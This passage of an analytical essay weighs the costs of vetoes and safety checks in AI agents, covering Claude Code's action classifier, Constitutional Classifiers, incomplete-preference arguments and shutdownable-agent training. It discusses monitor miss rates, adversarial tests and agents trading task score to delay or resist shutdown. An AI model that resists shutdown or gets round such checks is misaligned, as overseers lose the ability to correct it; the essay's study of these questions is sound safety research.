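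The second stage saves little time if each false block leads to only one ten-second retry. On the assumed times, the first stage alone would slow the agent by a factor of about 1.035, compared with 1.016 for both stages. Saving less than 2% of the agent's time seems too small a benefit to justify missing more than twice as many dangerous actions. The stronger reason for the second stage is that it reduces how often the agent must stop for the user, which happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At the first stage's false-block rate of 8.5%, harmless actions alone would produce twenty blocks after about 235 checks. At the 0.4% rate for both stages, that would take about 5,000 checks.

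Later results suggest that the gate can miss less without becoming slow. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the gate had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study. Misses fell from 12% to 7% in a separate test using deliberately hostile examples from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, mainly because the classifier received more information about the system it was protecting. These tests used different cases from the 52 in March, so the figures don't form a trend. Builders can always make a check faster by letting it miss more, so its delay is hard to judge without its miss rate.

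In August, Anthropic also stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the classifier's computation, and planned to do the same for other customers. The computation still costs Anthropic money, but subscribers comparing prices no longer see a charge for it.

### The falling computing cost of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that stop a language model from giving out dangerous information, particularly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Its 2026 successor adds about 1%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

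*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced separate filters for questions and answers with one classifier that reads each answer together with its question. This classifier was harder to fool but used 50% more computation than the old pair. A smaller classifier was then added in front of it, which used about a third as much computation and passed on only about 10% of the traffic. Together, the two use roughly 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the computation needed to run the large classifier on everything. With newer and more efficient models as well, the system used 27.8% as much computation as the original version.

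The small classifier now accounted for about 77% of the system's computation, because it still processed all the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. In their worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system uses 3.5% as much computation as the original one.

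Unlike in Claude Code's gate, missed errors fell along with the computation required. Testers trying to defeat the filters found about 0.019 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in the original version and 0.005 in the final one. One likely reason is that the errors of the probe and the external classifier are less correlated than those of two external classifiers, so combining their scores catches more.

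The improvement in false blocks is smaller than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares a 0.38% rise in refusals under the 2025 system with a refusal rate of 0.05% under the new one. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured the older design on production traffic, where its refusal rate was 0.073%.

Only a company with access to a model's internal workings can build such a probe. If the furniture maker buys its planner from a developer and adds its own privacy part, it will probably have to pay for separate model calls. These classifiers also detect only a narrow range of harmful content, which is easier to do with little computation than predicting the consequences of a contract.

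### Where delay still decides

A half-second check is far too slow for high-frequency trading. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, studied nine weeks of messages to and from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade. When several firms raced to trade on an outdated price, the winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A half-second check takes at least 50,000 times as long as that lead. The average race was worth about £2, but they estimate that such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

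The slowdown formula can underestimate the loss in a race, where the slower agent may get nothing, however small the gap. The formula implies that an agent that works 1.6% more slowly loses about 1.6% of its output, which is a reasonable estimate for a task like ordering timber.

The value of speed also depends on the rules of the market. Exchanges generally process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. If they matched orders in frequent batches instead, a lead of a few microseconds would rarely be worth anything. And if every trading firm had to run a check that took them all equally long, none would fall behind the others.

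Weapons raise a similar problem, but no exchange can change the rules for both sides. Gwern reports that by 2019, despite earlier assurances about human control, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. This is evidence of pressure against human approval, but a fast internal check might survive that pressure. A program could compare a target's position with a list of protected sites in the time available, but a model that needs twenty seconds to decide whether an unlisted building is a hospital would probably be too slow.

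## The gains a veto rule passes up

Even a check that takes no time can lose money by blocking a worthwhile deal. The haulier's £9,000 offer to the furniture maker is a simple example, but an owner who asked for a privacy veto has little reason to object to losing that deal. *Why Not Subagents?* raises the more serious objection that vetoes also make an agent pass up gains that all its parts would welcome. Those losses would protect nothing, so we should expect competition to favour agents that avoid them.

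### Two vetoes and a pizza

Wentworth and Lorell use themselves as the example. They have to share a pizza, and they value the toppings differently.

| Value to | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David start with one pizza, receive random offers to swap it for another, and accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

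No utility function describes the pair's joint preferences. If "no preference" meant equal value, anchovy would have the same value as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal value, but the pair prefers one to the other. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if they include three options like these, where B is preferred to A but C is unranked against both.

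The loss appears only on average, and it is easy to overlook because the pair would accept a direct swap of mushroom for pepperoni. Suppose they start half their evenings with mushroom and half with anchovy, and get at most one offer each evening. They have a 20% chance of being offered anchovy when they start with mushroom, and a 60% chance of being offered pepperoni when they start with anchovy. If both keep their vetoes, they never swap.

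### A contract that gives up vetoes

John could promise to stop vetoing the swap from mushroom to anchovy if David promises to stop vetoing the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the assumed numbers, this simple exchange is bad for David because offers of pepperoni come more often than offers of anchovy.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
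| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| John gives his up, and David does so with probability 1/3 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

They can solve this with a lottery, which they draw when they sign. If David's veto lapses with probability 1/3, the pair move from mushroom to anchovy on 10% of evenings and from anchovy to pepperoni on another 10%. Overall, they eat pepperoni more often, mushroom less often and anchovy as often as before, so both are better off.

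Wentworth and Lorell claim that this always works for strongly incomplete preferences. They take any such trio and add a preference for C over A with probability *p* and a preference for B over C with probability *q*. C becomes more frequent as *p* rises and less frequent as *q* rises. They start with both at 1, then lower whichever one has pushed C away from its original frequency until C returns to it. The net effect is a shift from A to B, which everyone prefers.

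If the preferences contain no such trio, the options fall into ordered groups, and the agent doesn't rank the options within a group. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only unified maximizers have nothing to gain from a further contract.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive sketch and point out several gaps. John and David need roughly the same beliefs about which offers will come, or they may not find probabilities that both accept. They could also disagree on how to divide the gain. And John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which Wentworth and Lorell call "inconsistent myopia". This combination makes more sense if someone else, such as a designer, chooses the preferences in advance.

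### Thornley's reply

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT who works on the shutdown problem, replied that the trading rule, not incomplete preferences, causes the loss. John and David follow a *myopic veto rule*, under which they compare each offer only with what they hold now.

The purchasing agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it has agreed terms with a discreet haulier (A) and could switch to a cheap one (B). The first haulier would then win it back with a £200 discount (A+). No customer data moves until the final contract starts. Under the myopic rule, the privacy part vetoes the switch to B, so the company pays full price, although no part prefers A to A+.

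Under Thornley's alternative, the *Caprice Rule*, the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good by every part's measure and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. The agent rejects staying with A, because switching to B and back would end in A+. So it switches to B, and may then either return to A at the discounted price or stay with B, the cheap firm.

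The agent's preferences are still incomplete, because it doesn't rank A+ against B. It could swap A for B, later swap B for A, and then decline to swap A for a slightly improved B. An agent with complete preferences that was willing to swap in both directions would be indifferent between A and B, so it would accept the improved B.

Thornley then argues that if the agent can see which offers are coming, the Caprice Rule avoids the loss without a contract, and that if it can't see them, it doesn't know that it has missed anything and so has no reason to change its preferences.

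That leaves the far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent. Thornley grants that such a designer can sometimes gain by completing the agent's preferences, but not always. Suppose that two situations are equally likely. In one, only an agent that first chooses B gets an offer of A+. In the other, only an agent that first chooses A gets an offer of B+, an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of a dominated result is

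0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5.

Committing the agent to A or to B changes only *p*, so the chance stays at 0.5. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6, committing the agent to B lowers the chance to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer has to make the agent look ahead.

However, this example covers only commitments about the first choice. The designer could also commit the agent to accept A+ in place of B, and B+ in place of A. If the agent chooses A or B with equal probability and would otherwise keep what it has, its results change from 50% A and 50% B to 25% each of A, A+, B and B+. The chance of a dominated result is still 0.5, but every part does better on average. So the contract argument still holds in this example, at least for a designer who cares about averages.

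Philosophers disagree about whether the agent itself must prefer the new arrangement. There is no case in which every part prefers the new result to the old one, since a move from B to A+ gains privacy but costs money. One principle therefore permits the agent to have no preference between the two arrangements. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues against that principle and holds that an agent must prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes.

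### Offers the agent cannot foresee

Wentworth answered that even a far-sighted agent usually doesn't know which trades it will be able to make. When John and David consider swapping mushroom for anchovy, they can't tell whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Wentworth argued that small examples hide this problem because they implicitly assume that most trades can't happen.

Thornley extended the rule to cover this by treating each choice as a gamble. Suppose the discreet haulier has a 50% chance of offering its discount, which the agent would accept. Switching to the cheap firm is then an even gamble between A+ and B. Let the privacy part value A and A+ at 10 and B at 0, while the budget part values A at 0, A+ at 2 and B at 10. The gamble is worth 5 to the privacy part and 6 to the budget part, while staying with A is worth 10 and 0. Neither choice is better for both parts, so the agent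 may stay with A without following a dominated strategy.

This defends the agent's rationality, but the company still loses its £200. With these values, the privacy part objects to switching unless the discount is certain. An agent could recover more by applying the rule once, to its policy for a year's purchasing, so that the privacy part could accept a risk on one order in return for a concession on another. But if policies can include lotteries, any policy that can't be improved for every part at once also maximises some weighted sum of the parts' values. An agent following such a policy would act that year as some unified maximiser would.

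### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) formalised Thornley's reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks from the plans that are acceptable when it chooses, and may pick any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. The agent's preferences may be incomplete, but its strict preferences must not form a cycle.

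Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is *invulnerable*, meaning that its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never passes up a sure gain. One version of the result covers agents that make a new plan at each step, as long as the probability of a chance event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Another covers agents that reason backwards from their final choices, and doesn't need this condition. A more ordinary rule for reasoning backwards can still miss a sure gain when preferences are incomplete.

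The general claim in *Why Not Subagents?*, that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy, is therefore false. It holds for agents that use the myopic veto rule, and perhaps for others that plan badly.

Another worry is that an agent using Petersen's rule might come to behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen compares such an agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still chose its direction arbitrarily. New options that the agent had never considered can narrow its later choices, but Petersen proves that this narrowing can't exceed the number of mutually incomparable options and doesn't happen at all if no new outcomes appear.

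Wentworth still objected that an agent that settles on a plan at the start and then acts like a maximizer may protect its off switch as stubbornly as any other maximizer, and that having had other plans to choose from doesn't make it safer. Petersen replied that the same agent might choose differently if offered the same options again, and that Thornley's proposal adds other conditions to stop it from tampering with the switch.

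Another reader raised a problem with looking ahead that seems harder to avoid. An agent that switches to B because B leads to A+ has crossed a gap between unranked options to gain something. If the gap lies between being switched off and staying on, builders want the agent never to spend effort crossing it. Looking ahead may therefore recover some of the lost gains by weakening the protection the gap was supposed to provide.

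Petersen's theorems also give little support to most checks now in use. Claude Code's classifier and Chrome's critic judge proposed actions one at a time, so they are closer to a myopic veto than to Petersen's rule. A check that judged whole plans could allow an odd-looking step that leads to a good outcome, but it would have to predict more and would probably take longer.

### When pooling can benefit every member

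In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when agents can all gain by combining into one. They model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with more probability on the outcomes it favours. The agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that outcome.

*Linear pooling* averages the members' probabilities, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide. *Logarithmic pooling* raises each member's probabilities to a power that reflects the member's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to one. This acts like a soft veto, because an outcome tends to stay unlikely if one member gives it almost no probability.

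Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling has the same limit for two agents with different distributions when there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, it can make every member strictly better off.

Suppose the budget part gives 70% to a compromise haulier that is fairly cheap and fairly discreet, 29.9% to the cheapest haulier and 0.1% to the most discreet one. The privacy part also gives the compromise 70% but swaps the other two figures. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives the compromise about 95.3%, and each part's average welfare rises from −0.618 to −0.531. Linear pooling leaves the compromise at 70%, gives each of the others 15%, and lowers each part's average welfare to about −1.467.

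Both parts gain because the pool picks their shared favourite more often than either would alone. But either part would do better, at −0.357, by always picking that favourite, as a unified maximizer would. The theorem therefore shows that a group can benefit all its members if they would otherwise choose partly at random. It doesn't show that a committee outperforms a maximizer, and it gives only weak support to Ngo's broader claim that coalitions outlast dictatorships.

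### The developer's gain and the buyer's standard

A developer that competes for customers may be in the same position as Thornley's far-sighted designer. It can study a million past purchases, learn which offers tend to follow which, and adjust a short-sighted agent before selling it. If completing the agent's preferences improves the agent's average results, the developer has a reason to complete them, even though the agent doesn't.

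But the contract argument measures losses by the standards of the agent's parts, while customers judge the agent by their own. Suppose one order in fifty carries a £200 discount that the agent can get only by switching away and back. The myopic rule then loses an average of £4 per order, or 0.08% on orders worth £5,000, which the company may never notice. A missed chance to get slightly better privacy at the same price would be even harder to notice.

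Customers can also object to losses that aren't losses by the parts' standards. The Caprice Rule would never recover the £9,000 haulage deal, because the privacy part ranks every version of it below no deal. This more ordinary kind of loss is the main reason to accept that vetoes pass up gains, and it can be far larger than the loss in the pizza example.

The veto's cost to the furniture maker depends on how much the company values its customers' privacy. If it values that privacy at £12,000, a unified agent with the right weights would also refuse, so the veto costs nothing. At the earlier figure of £4,000, the veto costs £5,000. If the company has never settled on a value, its preferences may be incomplete, and the loss has no definite size. A unified agent would still have to act on some figure, and the company might dislike the result.

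Competition also does not necessarily eliminate preferences that break the rules of expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect agents with such preferences from exploitation, and von Widekind on how such preferences can be stable under evolution. Neither work is about companies choosing between software agents. Even if markets protect an agent with vetoes from exploitation, it could still lose sales to a better product.

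### Training agents to have incomplete preferences

The theory leaves open whether developers can train such preferences into an agent without making it worse at its job. One test is Thornley's proposal for the shutdown problem, which is to train an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agent tries to do well in a short run or in a long one, but has no preference about which it gets, so it should not give anything up to delay being switched off. In effect, the agent has one part for each possible length, and it reliably chooses one action over another if the first is better for some part and worse for none.

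Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this with very simple agents in a single small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and tested them on 200 grids not used in training. The agents moved around collecting coins and could press a button to postpone shutdown.

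In training, an agent played the same grid 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier runs. Its reward for a coin of value *c* on run *i* was

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *a* is how often it had already chosen a run of this length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ was 0.9. Suppose that the agent has chosen the long run twice and there are two lengths. On its third run, choosing long again multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing short multiplies it by about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

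Cullen and colleagues measured *usefulness* as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length of its run. On the unseen grids, the agents with incomplete preferences scored 11% or 18% higher than ordinary agents, depending on the learning algorithm. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice reduced overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely). The agents with incomplete preferences also learnt about as quickly as the ordinary ones.

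This measure of usefulness leaves out the agents' main loss, which is the coins they miss by not always choosing the longer run. In one grid, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the default shutdown, or press the button to delay shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent that always presses the button gets 4. An agent that presses it half the time averages 3, a quarter less, yet both get a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would better match the everyday meaning of "usefulness". They avoided that measure because an agent would have to prefer the longer run to score well on it.

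Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the lost performance a high "safety tax" and points out that it can grow without limit. If the second coin is worth *V*, the ordinary agent gets *V* and the other gets 1 + *V*/2, so the gap widens as *V* grows. With two equally likely lengths, the loss approaches half of the ordinary agent's coins but never exceeds it. With *k* lengths, the share lost can approach 1 − 1/*k*. Thorstad also doubts that existing arguments show resistance to shutdown is dangerous enough to justify accepting this loss.

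The loss also appears in language models. In a fuller version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between short and long tasks. In one example, a policy memo could score 7 with the default running time or 10 with more. Across the test prompts, Qwen chose the longer run 99.5% of the time before training and 48.7% afterwards. At those rates, the expected score on such a memo would drop from almost 10 to about 8.5, even though measured usefulness stayed at its maximum. A customer who received the weaker memo about half the time would surely notice.

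Other prompts let the models accept a lower score to change when shutdown was likely to happen. In one of them, a model drafting a speech could give up one point, whether the run was short or long, for a better chance of the longer run, which scored higher. This trade raised the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5. Training cut the average probability of making such a trade from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The models became more willing to accept shutdown, as intended, but gave up some expected score.

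Llama also made a mistake that the theory doesn't require. The trained model was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at both lengths. Declining to do so is a dominated choice by the standard the training was supposed to teach. Qwen generally chose correctly in such cases, so the error seems to come from how the training generalised and not from incomplete preferences.

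These agents are only a partial test of vetoes. They choose at random between unranked options, while a veto-structured agent stays with its default. They also lose only on tasks where the agent can gain by running longer. The purchasing agent would lose almost nothing on a routine timber order, but an agent that can ask for another day to finish a report might often stop too early.

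## Errors a committee stops and good actions it blocks

A veto that delays an agent by half a second and occasionally blocks a good deal is still worth having if it prevents enough damage. The third premise of the argument from competition is that vetoes don't prevent enough damage to justify the time and computation they use and the gains they block. Economists have studied much the same trade-off since the 1980s, mostly in committees whose members want the same result but sometimes misjudge proposals. Their findings therefore apply best to ensembles and filters, and less well to subagents with different goals.

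### How unanimity changes the two kinds of error

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models project screening by people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In the simplest version, each committee member independently approves a good project with probability *p* and a bad one with probability *e*. If all *n* members must approve, a good project passes with probability *p*ⁿ and a bad one with probability *e*ⁿ. Both probabilities fall as the committee grows, but *e*ⁿ falls much faster if *e* is much smaller than *p*.

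Suppose again that 90% of the purchasing agent's proposals would each gain the furniture maker £100, and the other 10% would each lose it £2,000. If we count £100 as 1, a bad action costs 20. Let each member have *p* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.2. The expected value per proposal is then

0.9*p*ⁿ − 0.1 × 20 × *e*ⁿ.

This comes to 0.455 with one member, 0.732 with two, 0.756 with three and 0.730 with four. Three members already stop 99.2% of the bad proposals, so a fourth can stop very few more, but it still blocks 5% of the good proposals the others pass.

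If a bad action causes a loss of only 1, a single member (0.835) does better than two (0.808). Adding a member to a committee of *n* loses 0.9*p*ⁿ(1 − *p*) in good actions and saves 0.1*Le*ⁿ(1 − *e*), where *L* is the loss from a bad action. With these numbers, a second member is worth adding if *L* is above about 2.7, a third if it is above 12.7, and a fourth if it is above 60. The third premise can therefore be true where mistakes do little damage, as with an agent's stationery orders, but false where they do more, as with its contracts with hauliers.

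In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz also weigh these gains against the cost of evaluating each proposal. The third member in the example adds about 0.023, or £2.34 per proposal. A manager who earns £30 an hour and spends five minutes on each proposal costs £2.50, so a human third member would cost slightly more than they add. A classifier that takes half a second per proposal would cost much less than it adds.

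The model assigns a blocked proposal a value of zero. An agent that can replan will often find something nearly as good, so wrongly blocking a good proposal does less harm than it does in the model. But replanning also gives bad proposals more chances to pass. A committee of three under unanimity passes 0.8% of bad proposals. If the members judged each version afresh, a planner that submitted twenty versions of a bad plan would get at least one through about 15% of the time. Claude Code limits such retries by stopping for the user after three blocks in a row.

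### Rules that tolerate an objection

Unanimity is the strictest *k*-of-*n* rule. In general, a good proposal passes with probability

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. For bad proposals, *e* replaces *p*.

| Rule | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Value if a bad action costs 20 | Value if it costs 1 |
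|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 100% | −1.100 | 0.800 |
| 1 of 1 | 95.0% | 20.0% | 0.455 | 0.835 |
| 2 of 2 | 90.3% | 4.0% | 0.732 | 0.808 |
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 0.8% | 0.756 | 0.771 |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 0.685 | 0.883 |
| 3 of 4 | 98.6% | 2.7% | 0.833 | 0.885 |

Requiring approval from three of the four checks is the best rule in the table at either cost. A builder with four equally good, independent checks would therefore lose money by giving each a veto. This is a difficulty for agents with internal vetoes, because a rival could keep the same checks, tolerate one objection and do better.

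The reason is close to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If an odd number of jurors vote on a question with a right answer, and each is independently right with the same probability *r* above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards one as the jury grows. With *r* at 0.7, a majority of three jurors is right 78% of the time and a majority of fifteen is right 95% of the time. If *r* is below one half, adding jurors makes the majority worse. Requiring unanimity gives no such guarantee, because even if the members are very good, as long as each makes some mistakes, the chance *p*ⁿ that all *n* of them approve a good action approaches zero as *n* grows, and a large enough committee approves almost nothing.

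But the theorem is about jurors who want the same verdict. If the privacy part objects to selling the customer list and two other parts approve, they have outvoted a part with a different interest rather than corrected a mistake.

People also change how they vote when the rule changes. *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, by Piezunka and Schilke, describes a venture capital firm, Draper Fisher Jurvetson, that wanted to invest more, so it let any single committee member approve an investment. Members then became much less willing to vote yes, and the new rule did not have the effect the firm wanted. Piezunka and Schilke found the same tendency in an experiment where participants voted as partners in such a firm. Members want to be surer before voting yes when their vote alone can approve the investment. So *p* and *e* are not fixed, and a comparison like the table above overstates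 how much changing the rule will change a human committee's decisions.

A classifier with a fixed threshold won't adjust itself in this way, but its builder can adjust it, much as Anthropic did with the first stage of Claude Code's classifier. A fairer comparison between unanimity and a three-of-four rule would use the best threshold for each. Unanimity would then do better than in the table, because the builder could make its members more lenient.

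### Mistakes that members share

All these figures assume that the members' mistakes are independent. Let ρ be the correlation between two members' mistakes, where 0 means none and 1 means that they always err together. Two members under unanimity then both pass a bad proposal with probability

*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*).

Suppose a committee has two members, either of whom can veto an action, and each wrongly approves a bad action with probability *e* = 0.2. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, both approve a bad action 4% of the time. This rises to 12% if ρ is 0.5 and 20% if ρ is 1, when the second member makes the same errors as the first and so stops none of them.

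Correlation also reduces false blocks, because the members tend to block the same good proposals. In the example with damaging bad actions, the value of a two-member committee falls linearly from 0.732 at ρ = 0 to 0.455 at ρ = 1, so adding the second member never does harm here. But if the members' false blocks are independent and their failures to block bad proposals have a correlation above about 0.87, two members do worse than one, even before counting the cost of running the second.

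Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, compared 27 versions of one program, written at two universities from a single specification. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who edits the newsletter *The Embedded Muse*. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

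Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem their programmers had worked on. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, raise a more general difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that engineers cannot establish independence by experiment when failures have to be extremely rare. If two checks each miss one bad action in a thousand, and their failures are independent, about one bad action in a million will get past both. A developer would need to test several million bad actions to confirm that rate. Such testing is hardest for the disasters that people most want vetoes to prevent.

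N-version programming was expensive because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models write programs cheaply, but programs written by these models may again share mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard, 71 on another and 20 on a task of rating CVs. Two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong often picked the same wrong answer. Two versions of Meta's Llama, one built from the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, while a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87%. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so upgrading each member of an ensemble may make the members less able to catch each other's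 mistakes. Part of the correlation might be harmless, though, because strong models tend to fail only on the hardest questions and on those where the answer key is wrong.

In a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote included weaker models, so this partly compares a mixed group with its strongest member. But a company can usually identify the strongest model and would save money by running only that one.

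At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. According to the benchmark, voting can't recover those answers because nobody knows which model to believe. Stopping a dangerous action by veto is easier in this respect, because only one member has to notice the problem. If models' verdicts on dangerous actions followed the same pattern, a large panel with vetoes would miss very few of them. It would also block a great many good actions, because any mistaken objection would be enough to stop one.

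These studies mostly measure agreement on *which* wrong answer to give. For checks that output only yes or no, how often they err on the same cases matters more, because two such checks that are both wrong must agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a paper on panels of models as judges. By a standard formula for averaging, *n* judges with correlation ρ are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine would be worth two if ρ were about 0.44.

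Developers can reduce the correlation by making the checks work in different ways, as Anthropic does by pairing a probe with a separate classifier, or by giving them different information, as Google does with Chrome's critic. Three copies of one model reading the same contract from a haulier would probably be a much weaker safeguard than one copy with access to a list of the haulier's past data leaks.

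### Distrusting a plan without being able to refute it

A check can make different errors from the planner because it represents the problem in different terms. Ngo, who proved the pooling theorems with Lee and Kondor, thinks this is an important reason to build agents as coalitions. Suppose the purchasing agent's planner proposes to cut the cost of timber with a chain of options contracts in three currencies. Another part has no information about options, so it can't find a flaw in the plan. But its record of past plans shows that those with many steps that all had to go right usually failed. Ngo argues that such a part should be able to object on that ground alone. If the builder made all parts describe the world in the planner's terms, some of the other parts' information would be lost, much as a merged political party tends to neglect concerns that one of its factions used to represent.

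The Sah and Stiglitz model gives this argument some support. Suppose the single member in the example is joined by a crude part that passes 90% of good plans and 50% of bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, the expected value rises from 0.455 to 0.570. A second copy of the original member would raise it only to 0.483 if ρ were 0.9, even though that member is a much better judge than the crude part. The crude part lowers the expected value if it blocks more than about 23% of good plans, which could easily happen with a planner whose good plans look strange.

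A unified agent can take the crude part's distrust as advice without giving it a veto, and that will often be enough. Advice fails if the planner is overconfident, because an agent that has found a clever argument for a plan can usually find another for discounting the warning. Ngo's argument is therefore a strong case for keeping several ways of thinking inside an agent, but a weaker one for letting each of them block actions.

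Ngo accepts that the advantage would vanish for an ideal planner. Stockfish, a chess program, plays moves that break every rule of thumb, and they work because it has calculated so many continuations. Ngo points out that it still has weaknesses that neural-network engines can exploit. Ngo expects coalitions and ideal maximizers to behave alike only once agents can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, a level Ngo considers well beyond superintelligence.

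In the model, checks could stop being worthwhile much earlier. If the planner improves until only 1% of its proposals are bad, the average value per proposal is 0.901 with the original member alone and 0.826 with the crude part added. The agent is still far from perfect, but its bad proposals are too rare to justify blocking a tenth of its good ones. This holds only if a bad action still loses 20. Companies tend to give better agents bigger jobs, and if a bad action then loses 200, the crude part becomes worthwhile again. Average values also understate the harm of a loss large enough to bankrupt the company.

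### Whether groups of people decide more slowly

After serving as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Alan Blinder thought that committees were slow to act. Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested this on Princeton students in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* In their first experiment, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that was half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the students had to guess which colour. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for each draw between the change and the guess.

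A hundred students played in twenty groups of five. Each student played 30 rounds alone and 60 with their group. The groups decided half of their rounds by majority vote and half by unanimous agreement. This gave about 3,000 individual rounds and 1,200 group rounds from the same people.

| | Alone | In groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 6.40 draws | 6.60 draws |
| Correct guesses | 84.3% | 89.3% |
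| Average score | 83.7 | 86.8 |

The differences in accuracy and score were statistically significant, but the difference in delay was not. The groups' advantage in accuracy shrank from 5 percentage points to 2.9 when Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds of each type, when players were still learning. Groups were no slower under unanimity (6.34 draws) than under majority rule (6.85 draws), and their accuracy was almost identical.

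In the second experiment, students set interest rates in a simulated economy for twenty quarters, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. They had to detect and respond to a hidden shock. Groups took 2.30 quarters to respond and individuals took 2.45, which again was not a significant difference. Groups also scored higher, by almost the same margin as with the urn. A later experiment, *Leadership in Groups*, broadly repeated these results and found that groups of eight did only very slightly better than groups of four, and that a designated leader didn't help.

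These experiments measured delay by how much evidence the players waited for. Blinder and Morgan did not time the discussions, though they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. We can therefore learn little from the results about how much time a committee adds to each decision. But the results do count against the idea that a committee will wait for much more evidence before acting, which would be a serious handicap for an agent in a changing market.

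The unanimity result calls for more caution. Once three or four students agreed, the others almost always gave in at once, so majority decisions became unanimous anyway. No student was there to protect a separate interest. A privacy part that never gives in could block a decision for ever, and these experiments don't measure how much harm that would do.

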